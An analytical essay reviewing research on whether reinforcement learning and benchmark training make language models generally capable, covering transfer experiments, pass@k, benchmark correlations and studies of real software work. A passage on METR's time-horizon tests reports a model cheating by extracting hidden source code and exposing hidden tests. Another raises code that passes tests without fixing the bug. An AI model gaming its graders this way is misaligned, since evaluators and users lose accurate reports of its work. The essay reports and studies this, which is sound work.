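Learning from its own attempts doesn't always protect a model's other abilities. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. In ALFWorld the agent does household chores, in WebShop it looks for a product that fits a description, in Sokoban it pushes a box to a target, and in SciWorld it carries out laboratory tasks. Before this training, the agent had practised on examples from every environment except Sokoban. The table shows its success rates, with the trained environment in bold:

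| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

The agent improved by 20 to 61 points in the environment it trained in and got worse in all twelve comparisons with other environments. This fits Sutskever's suggestion that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded, and it resembles the losses that Shibaev and colleagues at JetBrains found in coding models.

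This result seems to contradict Huan and colleagues, who found that the copy of their model trained with reinforcement learning improved on almost every test. The starting models probably explain part of the difference. Huan and colleagues started with a model straight from pre-training, which had never learned to answer questions properly. It scored only 10.7% on multiple-choice questions about planning, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Almost any training that teaches such a model to give a clear answer will raise its scores on unrelated tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already learned to do this, so further training had less room to improve its scores and was more likely to lower them.

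The agent lost an average of 6.7 points in the other environments after training in ALFWorld, compared with 3.7 after Sokoban and 2.2 after SciWorld. Similarity between the training and test environments didn't explain the differences. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve manipulating objects in rooms, yet the agent did better in SciWorld after training in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (13.0%), than after training in ALFWorld (10.0%). Liu and colleagues suggest that training preserves other abilities better when the environment gives the agent a lot of information to sort through and requires long plans. They call the evidence indicative, and with only four environments, many other properties could fit the same ranking.

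Liu and colleagues tested whether the agent lost more elsewhere after ALFWorld training simply because it had learned more there. They trained it in Sokoban for twice as long, which raised its gain there to 68 points, compared with 61 in ALFWorld. It still lost less elsewhere, an average of 4.7 points compared with 6.7 after ALFWorld training.

They also tried several ways to reduce the losses:

- **Irrelevant text.** They added distracting details to what the agent read in half of its attempts, such as a remark about the colour of a wall. After WebShop training, its ALFWorld score was 25.8% instead of 17.0%, and it did nearly as well in WebShop itself. The effect was usually positive, though in some cases small or slightly negative.
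- **Earlier imitation.** Without the initial practice on examples, Sokoban training lowered the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%. With it, the score fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. But performance on Sokoban, which the examples left out, became more fragile.
- **Written reasoning.** An agent that trained in ALFWorld without reasoning in writing before each action succeeded in WebShop 1.0% of the time, compared with 30.5% for one that did. In another run, leaving out the reasoning slightly raised the score in ALFWorld itself, so a developer who looked only at the trained task might well have removed it.

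Except for one case with the irrelevant text, these measures reduced the loss without turning it into a clear gain.

### More tasks and more varied tasks

Training a model in one environment does little to preserve the abilities it needs in others, so the obvious remedy is to train it in many. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used 300 small environments, each a program that generates problems of one kind and checks the answers. They also combined environments, so that if one program produces a list of numbers and another takes such a list as input, a model can be asked to apply both in turn.

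The combined problems took four forms. The model had to work through a chain of up to twelve steps, solve up to twelve unrelated problems together, put shuffled steps in the right order, or pick the right steps from a set that included decoys. Two copies of each model then trained on the same number of problems, one on the environments singly and the other on combinations. Their average scores on six benchmarks that played no part in building the environments were:

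| Model | Before training | 300 environments singly | Combined environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |

After training on combinations, both models improved on every benchmark, including tests of programming, following instructions and understanding long documents. Training on a single agent environment had the opposite effect. But the gains are small, and 300 environments used singly added only 0.6 and 1.3 points. Combining environments also makes the problems longer and harder, so it isn't clear how much of the further gain comes from variety. Xiang and colleagues report that combinations of 50 environments worked about as well as 300 used singly. The number of tasks therefore seems to matter less than what the model has to do in them, as *Hybrid-Gym* also found for coding agents.

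Robots show a similar pattern. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, further trained general-purpose robot models on increasingly large and varied sets of tasks. Models trained on too narrow a set forgot how to do other tasks. With enough variety, the forgetting stopped and the models got better at tasks they hadn't been trained on, even with new types of object. Including tasks that called for different strategies was particularly important.

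The training method mattered too. The best results came from training a second network, called a critic, to estimate how good each possible action is, and then training the robot model to prefer actions the critic rated highly. Having the robot model imitate its own successful attempts helped less with unseen tasks, so learning from one's own behaviour can't fully explain transfer, at least in robots. Korniak and colleagues also note that the practised and unseen tasks have to be related, and consider improvement on arbitrary tasks unrealistic.

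Narrow training doesn't always harm other abilities. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained copies of a model with 9 billion weights to write prompts for another model. Each copy trained on only one of three benchmarks, but all of them wrote better prompts than the original model for a fourth benchmark that none had seen. Writing a useful prompt requires finding out what the other model gets wrong, and much of that skill is the same for any subject.

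### New ability or greater reliability

Even when reinforcement learning raises scores on new problems, researchers disagree about whether it adds an ability or makes an existing one more reliable. They usually measure the difference with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

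1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

Training has quadrupled the model's ordinary accuracy, but given enough attempts, the untrained model solves more.

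*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. In one experiment, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. On another mathematics benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version did. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

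Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, because a model that makes many attempts at a numerical answer will eventually hit the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised then, makes a model find its good solutions more often without giving it new ones. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, however, raised scores at every k.

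Several later papers dispute the conclusion or limit it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but as training continued, the model stopped solving a growing number of others. A flat or falling total of solvable problems can therefore hide real gains. Updates from the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updates from easier ones could lower it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) advises developers to report which problems a model can no longer solve, and to protect its ability to solve those it gets right only occasionally.

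*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that methods of this kind make no progress if the model never produces a correct answer. This follows from the GRPO formula, which gives every attempt an advantage of zero when all eight fail. But a model can get better at problems it currently fails by practising ones it can solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this by the model's success rate on each step of a solution. If a model gets each of twenty steps right 60% of the time, it completes the whole chain about once in 27,000 attempts, and would probably fail 256 times in a row. If practice on shorter problems raises the figure to 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, so one could call this greater reliability, but it is a new ability for anyone who needs the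 problem solved.

Models may need to be taught to combine steps they already know. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested whether models could combine facts they had memorised with facts in the prompt. Models trained to imitate solutions to such questions got 90% right when the facts and patterns of reasoning were familiar, but 18% when they were new. Reinforcement learning closed much of this gap, but only if the model had first mastered the two component skills separately. Knowing the separate skills was not enough in *Select and Improve* (2026), where reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five problems if it had already seen examples with two, but achieved nothing if it had seen only single problems.

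In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found wider transfer in Countdown. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions with a bracket arrangement they had never seen. They remained weak at certain deep, lopsided arrangements.

Which measure matters depends on how the model is used. A programmer with good tests can let a model try 256 times and keep a version that passes, so a drop in pass@256 makes the model less useful for that work. Someone who asks for advice on a contract has no such tests and needs the first answer to be right. Neither measure shows how broad a gain is, since a model that gets more reliable at checking its work may improve at nearly everything, while one that learns a new technique for integrals may improve only at integrals.

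### From small open models to frontier training

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion weights and a few hundred training steps. There are reasons to expect broader gains in frontier models. Stronger models seem to learn more general lessons from the same data. When Ren and colleagues gave identical mathematics training to two sizes of Qwen3, the model with 14 billion weights gained 17.6 points on LiveCodeBench and the one with 8 billion gained 1.9. Even smaller models tended to copy the length of the training solutions without becoming much better at reasoning. Companies can also train on many kinds of task at once, which can partly avoid the danger shown by experiments with one environment.

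Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a model closer to frontier scale, with 124 billion weights, of which it uses only about 5 billion for each token. They used reinforcement learning to train it to build small web applications, which raised its pass rate on a benchmark for that task by 14.4 points to 41.25%. They also report gains on other kinds of task and no losses on any they tested. This suggests that larger models can avoid the losses that Liu and colleagues found, but with only one model, we can't separate the effect of size from that of the task and the method.

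Other differences suggest instead that a frontier model's gains could be narrower. Companies can run reinforcement learning for much longer, and in the experiments of Yue and colleagues the range of problems the models could solve kept shrinking as training went on. Frontier developers also start from models that already answer questions well, so they can't count on the easy gains from teaching a base model to do so. The experiments on small models are therefore better at showing which choices affect breadth than at predicting how broad a frontier model's gains will be. To measure that directly, outsiders would need a copy of the frontier model from before its reinforcement learning, which companies rarely give them.

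## Correlations between benchmarks and the general factor

A popular argument for general ability is based on frontier models' public scores on dozens of benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so training must be improving something that helps with all of them. If training towards a benchmark taught a model only that benchmark's kind of task, its mathematics score would be a poor guide to its coding score.

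The correlation is real, but general ability is not the only thing that could produce it.

### How to find a general factor

Suppose five models take three benchmarks and get these invented scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 | −29 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 40 | −17 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 60 | −6 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 80 | +23 |
| E | 60 | 70 | 70 | +29 |

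The correlation is 0.9 between mathematics and coding, 0.8 between mathematics and law, and 0.6 between coding and law. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for a single number per model that captures as much of this pattern as possible. It subtracts each benchmark's average and finds the weighted sum that spreads the models out most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. (Researchers usually rescale the benchmarks first so that all have the same spread, as these already do.) For this table, the sum is

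0.62 × mathematics + 0.57 × coding + 0.54 × law

Model D is 10 points above average in mathematics, 10 in coding and 20 in law, so its score on the first component is 6.2 + 5.7 + 10.8, or about 23. This component accounts for 85% of the variance in the table. All its weights are positive and similar, so one can call it a general factor. A second component accounts for 14% of the variance and mainly separates models that are better at coding from models that are better at law.

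The size of the first component depends partly on how many benchmarks there are. If every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, its share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 63% of the variance in scores with four benchmarks but 51% with forty. A larger share in one study than in another therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its scores are more closely correlated.

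### Correlations in published scores

Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark does.

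Some of these correlations may be based on as few as five models. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Its data for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and those two models would rank in the same order even on tests of unrelated skills.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captures about half the variance, and its largest weights are all positive. The second captures barely more variance than one would expect from random data. It separates models that are relatively good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from models that are relatively good at vision and hard mathematics. The five models at the agentic end are all versions of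 Claude, and the five at the other end are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using those of similar models, which may make the data look more regular than they are.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a stronger factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They used factor analysis, which is similar to PCA but allows each benchmark some variation that it doesn't share with the others. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading (roughly, a correlation with the factor) above 0.76. They conclude that many current benchmarks measure much the same thing.

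### Whether the factor is shrinking

In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate. He called their common factor g, for general intelligence, and it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in a set of tests. Psychologists still dispute whether g is a single ability that causes the scores or only a summary of them. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. Language model benchmarks might likewise correlate because most reward following instructions and keeping track of several steps.

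Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for changes in the factor over time. He divided models into four periods and applied PCA to their scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024, with the first reasoning models | 4 | 64% |

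Krakauer interprets this as a sign that models improved uniformly while developers mainly made them larger, then began to specialise once reasoning models appeared. However, the fall to 64% is based on four models, which he says are too few to confirm a second factor. When he instead added models one by one to a growing sample, the first component stayed above 90%.

The drop could also occur without specialisation. Models from the same few months have similar overall ability, so luck and small strengths account for more of the differences between them. By late 2024 the best models scored close to the maximum on some of these tests, which leaves little variation to correlate.

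Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and correlated what was left. The ten correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He reads this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but removing the component would produce an average of about −0.25 with five benchmarks even if there were no specialisation. The benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model with a positive score on one benchmark must have negative scores elsewhere. The two strongly positive correlations are more informative. One was between the two harder tests, MATH and the science benchmark GPQA (0.59), and the other was between two easier ones, GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53).

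### Size, date and training for everything at once

Newer models are better at most things, so release date could explain much of the correlation. Krakauer tested this on the same 19 models by subtracting from each score the value that a straight-line trend predicts for the model's release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations remained positive, so models that scored above the trend on one benchmark still tended to score above it on the others.

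*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's number of weights predicts.

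Kearns then tried to separate ability from effects that belong to a particular test, such as confusing instructions. In a factor model, a model's score on task i is

score = L₁ · f₁ + L₂ · f₂ + … + e

where each f is one of the model's abilities, each L is how much task i depends on that ability, and e is whatever is peculiar to the task. An ordinary model of this kind produced one dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In his own version, the abilities depend on size, and the dominant factor gave way to three with 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

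His own comparison weakens this conclusion. The new version also changed the scale of the scores, replacing each score B with a multiple of

log( (B − c) / (1 − B) )

where c is the score from guessing. This stretches differences near the top and near guessing level. On a task with two options, going from 95% to 99% counts for more than going from 75% to 90%. With the new scale but without any information about size, the three factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split. The change of scale therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. Kearns's abilities also predicted scores on left-out tasks with a smaller average error than principal components did (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

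Neither Krakauer nor Kearns controlled for model size and date together. If larger models do better at everything because they learned more in pre-training, their ability is general, and size is one of its causes rather than an alternative to it. But that generality would come from pre-training, so it would not show that training towards benchmarks makes models more general.

The most serious objection to the argument from correlation is that developers may train for all the popular benchmarks at once. Epoch AI contrasts two imaginary worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do everything.

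Two causes could produce the invented scores above. Model E might understand all three subjects better than Model A because of some shared ability, or its developer might have paid for separate training sets in mathematics, coding and law, while A's developer could afford none. The correlations and the first component would be the same in either case.

Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in its second component. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Stronger evidence could come from checking whether scores on an unusual test that no model was trained for follow the general factor. But outsiders can't easily identify such a test because they don't know the models' training data. Tests on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the sample.

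Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test with three tasks from neuropsychology. Across ten models, the average score on these tasks correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which favours a broad factor. But one of the three tasks, a set of picture puzzles in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. This could mean that the puzzles require a separate ability, or that some models couldn't recognise the shapes accurately. In another task, a search for hidden tokens on a grid, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the picture. With only ten models, either correlation could also change considerably in a larger sample.

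Better data could separate the explanations:

| If scores rise together because of | One would expect | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| A general ability | Models to keep much the same order on unfamiliar kinds of task | New tests, given to models that finished training before the tests existed |
| Size and date | Little correlation among models of the same size and date | Many models from one period, trained with equal computing power |
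| Training for every popular benchmark | A large drop only on the tasks a model didn't practise | Copies of one model, each trained with a different kind of task left out |

Only the last comparison directly tests what benchmark-driven training contributes. A company could run it by excluding, for example, all mathematics from one copy's reinforcement learning and measuring how much that copy's mathematics score still rises.

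### Rankings after equal practice

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, equalised the models' preparation instead of trying to find out how each had been prepared. They ranked 61 open models twice on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. The first time, they tested each model as it was. The second time, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's own training examples before testing it, which required 1,464 copies.

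They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. For every pair of models, one checks whether two benchmarks favour the same model. Tau is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree:

| | Tested directly | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau across all benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Share of the first component | 70% | 86% |

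Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 76% of the pairs of models in the same order, and 0.76 means that they do so for 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the earlier disagreement evidently came from uneven preparation, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found for training on the test task.

To check whether fine-tuning had simply made the models more alike, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models, before fine-tuning, predicted texts written in 2025, after the models' release. For models straight from pre-training, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (0.78). Pre-training had apparently already set the order, and giving the models equal fine-tuning made it visible. For models that their developers had also trained to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51.

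Zhang and colleagues call what they measure a model's potential, rather than its present performance. A company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work should care about potential, and can probably learn a good deal about it from a few benchmarks. Someone who wants to use a model today needs to know how well it already does the task, and a high rank on another benchmark is a weaker guide to that.

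The experiment also did not test whether practice in one subject helped with another. The copy that practised school arithmetic took only the arithmetic test, and the copy that practised medical questions took only the medical test. The results show that some models learn better than others across many subjects. In Chollet's terms, this is better evidence about the learner than about the breadth of any skill it acquired.

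The researchers trained models for every benchmark separately, as developers do in Epoch AI's contingent world, and the general factor became stronger. A strong factor is therefore no evidence against task-by-task training, which weakens the argument from correlation. The factor may have strengthened because models with better pre-training gain more from each round of practice.

The models ranged from fewer than 200 million weights to 14 billion, which is wide enough to raise agreement under either method. This range can't explain why agreement increased, since the same models were used both times. But the researchers left out six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, so the method may work less well on tasks that are hard to teach with a little fine-tuning. Some companies also don't allow customers to fine-tune their models,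 and many newer benchmarks have no training examples.

### What a benchmark measures

A high correlation between two benchmarks can count against them if they are meant to measure different abilities. Kearns explains this with two requirements from psychology. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with a history quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, its scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

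Epoch AI's correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them show good convergent validity (benchmarks in the same category agree) but weak discriminant validity (benchmarks in different categories agree almost as much). For someone choosing a model for mathematics, a mathematics benchmark is therefore only slightly more informative than a coding one. When Zhang and colleagues tested models directly, their two mathematics benchmarks agreed with each other hardly more than the average pair of benchmarks did.

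Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) and found recurring weaknesses in how researchers define what they want to measure, choose tasks and score answers.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats validity as a property of the conclusion that somebody draws from a score, so the same benchmark can support one conclusion and not another. It recommends four steps:

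1. State exactly what one wants to conclude from the scores.
2. List the assumptions under which the conclusion would follow.
3. Collect evidence for and against each assumption.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

For ImageNet, this procedure can indicate which models are better at classifying images, but not how often they will be right on other images. One assumption is that the test represents the whole task, but 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. A model could gain several points by learning to tell terriers apart without getting better at recognising furniture.

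The general factor is much better evidence that a model with higher scores will probably do better on other benchmarks of the popular kinds than that it will do better at any intellectual task. The broader conclusion would follow only if the benchmarks were a fair sample of intellectual tasks and developers had not prepared for them more than for other tasks. The second assumption is doubtful because developers choose training tasks partly based on benchmarks.

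Choosing a model by its score also requires assuming that the score rewards what matters in use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* illustrates this with WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts. GraphCast, an AI model, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on several of the benchmark's main measures. But GraphCast's longer-range forecasts tend to be blurred, because a smooth forecast tends to avoid large errors when the outcome is uncertain. Common scores also often penalise errors about rare storms too lightly. A forecaster who issues storm warnings could therefore be worse off with the higher-scoring model.

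## Benchmark scores and results in real work

Comparing language models' benchmark scores with their results in work that nobody used as a training target can help test whether training towards benchmarks produces general ability. The results are often worse than expected from the scores, but a failure to generalise is only one possible reason.

Suppose a model resolves most of SWE-bench Verified but brings little benefit to a software company that adopts it:

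| Possible cause | How it would look at the company | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to generalise | The model has learned to satisfy tests rather than to write good code | Compare the model with its base model on the company's own tasks |
| Missing context | Nobody has told the model about the company's conventions | Supply the information and try again |
| Harder tasks | The work takes people days instead of an hour | Compare tasks that take people equally long |
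| Slow human review | Finished code waits for somebody to read it | Record how long each change waits |
| Organisational delay | The company releases new versions once a quarter | Keep measuring for several quarters |

Outsiders rarely have access to the base model that the first test requires. Studies of real work can therefore show a gap between benchmark scores and real results, and sometimes find another explanation for it, but they seldom prove that a model failed to generalise.

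### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

SWE-bench grades a repair with tests. On a real project, a maintainer, who is responsible for the code, decides whether to merge the repair into the official version. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards. It asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them who or what had written each one. The changes covered 95 issues and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

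Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model as good as the human authors would then score 100%.

METR's figures imply that about 58% of the models' changes passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%. The maintainers would have merged 68% of the human repairs, and dividing by that rate raises the models' 23% to 34%, which is still 24 points below the test score. The 68% is based on only 47 repairs, so it could be off by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. If the true rate were 55%, the gap would still be about 16 points.

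METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. This was true for 26 of the 27 issues it checked, though OpenAI's audit suggests that faulty tests are more common across the whole benchmark. If so, the real gap is somewhat smaller.

The maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's standards. They rejected others because they broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem, even though they had passed every test. Maintainers accepted hardly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of Opus 4's rejected changes worked and fell short only on quality. Its higher test score therefore reflected a real improvement that didn't show in the acceptance rate.

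METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a change after feedback from a maintainer, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. OpenAI also notes that the issues used in coding benchmarks often come from long discussions between people, so the description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match.

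Missing context is a good explanation for a change in the wrong style, but a poorer one for a change that leaves the bug in place. Training on automatic tests could encourage the second kind of change, because a model gets the same reward for it as for a proper repair if both pass the tests. METR's comparison can't show whether this happened.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results:

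P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b · (log H − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the horizon. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

The choice of grader can greatly change a model's measured horizon. On the SWE-bench issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR warns that these issues vary too little in length for precise estimates, but it considers the large difference reliable.

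In June 2026, METR (2026) ran into a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own set of longer software tasks. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate versions that exposed the hidden tests. The horizon depends on how one scores such attempts:

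| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%, and for several of them METR had no results left after it removed those that involved cheating.

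METR doesn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for somebody who wants the work done, because real work has no hidden answer to extract. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for software it didn't write.

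METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Reinforcement learning could produce this behaviour because it rewards any output the grader accepts, and the cheating might then generalise to new tests. But METR says the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat, and it doesn't trace the behaviour to the model's training.

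### Experiments with working developers

A model's score on tasks it does alone doesn't show how much it helps a person. In 2025, METR published a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had known for about five years on average. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

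As METR points out in its study of maintainers, the best models at the time could resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. This is compatible with the trial's result, because the benchmark measures how often a model succeeds, while the trial measured how much AI helps developers who already know the code. These developers need little help finding the bug, but they have to write prompts, wait for the answer, and check it against unwritten standards, so an assistant that is often right can still slow them down.

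The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. METR's 2026 follow-up estimated that AI reduced the time developers took by 18% in the original group and by 4% among new recruits. Both estimates are consistent with AI making no difference. METR suspects that they understate the time saved, because many developers had become so used to AI that they kept tasks out of the study rather than risk having to do them without it. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most.

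Larger studies have counted what developers produce. He and colleagues (July 2026) report that the number of pull requests authored by 802 developers rose to 2.09 times its baseline. This is a much bigger change than METR found, but the two studies measured different things. A developer can submit the same work as one pull request or as three, and a pull request may never become part of the product.

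Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) compared activity with finished software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but it raised releases by only 30%. One might take this as a sign that most of the extra code was worthless. But a gap of this size could also appear if all of the code were good, because writing code is only one part of making a release. If coding takes a share s of the total time and AI makes it m times as fast, the number of releases per month is multiplied by

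1 / (1 − s + s/m)

Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work: 36 hours writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. An increase of 180% means developers write code 2.8 times as fast, so the 36 hours shrink to about 13. The release now takes 77 hours, and the team can make 30% more releases in the same time. The 36 hours are an assumption chosen to make the numbers match, but not an unreasonable one.

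Slow review and organisational delay could therefore explain the whole gap between activity and releases, but so could poor code that developers later throw away. Telling these explanations apart would require following individual changes and recording whether they waited, came back for revision or failed.

### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the papers that the agents produced.

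The agents' ability seems to have partly transferred. They could write and run code for a question that was new to them, which developers can grade automatically during training. They did not produce research that a specialist found convincing. No program can check for that, so the agents might have had too little practice at it.

There are other possible explanations. Choosing what to investigate and deciding what the results show may be harder than writing the code, for people as well as models. The original authors had also lived with their questions for a long time and knew things that an agent would have had to discover. They also had their own answers in mind, which may have made them judge the agents' work more harshly. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human repairs, so it would help to know how often these authors would reject a capable colleague's attempt at the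 same question. Because the study covers only two papers, it is better evidence of where agents go wrong than of how often they do.

### A benchmark of long professional tasks

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a benchmark meant to be closer to ordinary work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and involve producing work such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Graders compare the model's work with a professional's. According to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.5 equalled or beat the professional on 84.9% of the tasks.

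Scores are far lower on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a newer benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, biology and law. It comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI. On the public leaderboard, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%.

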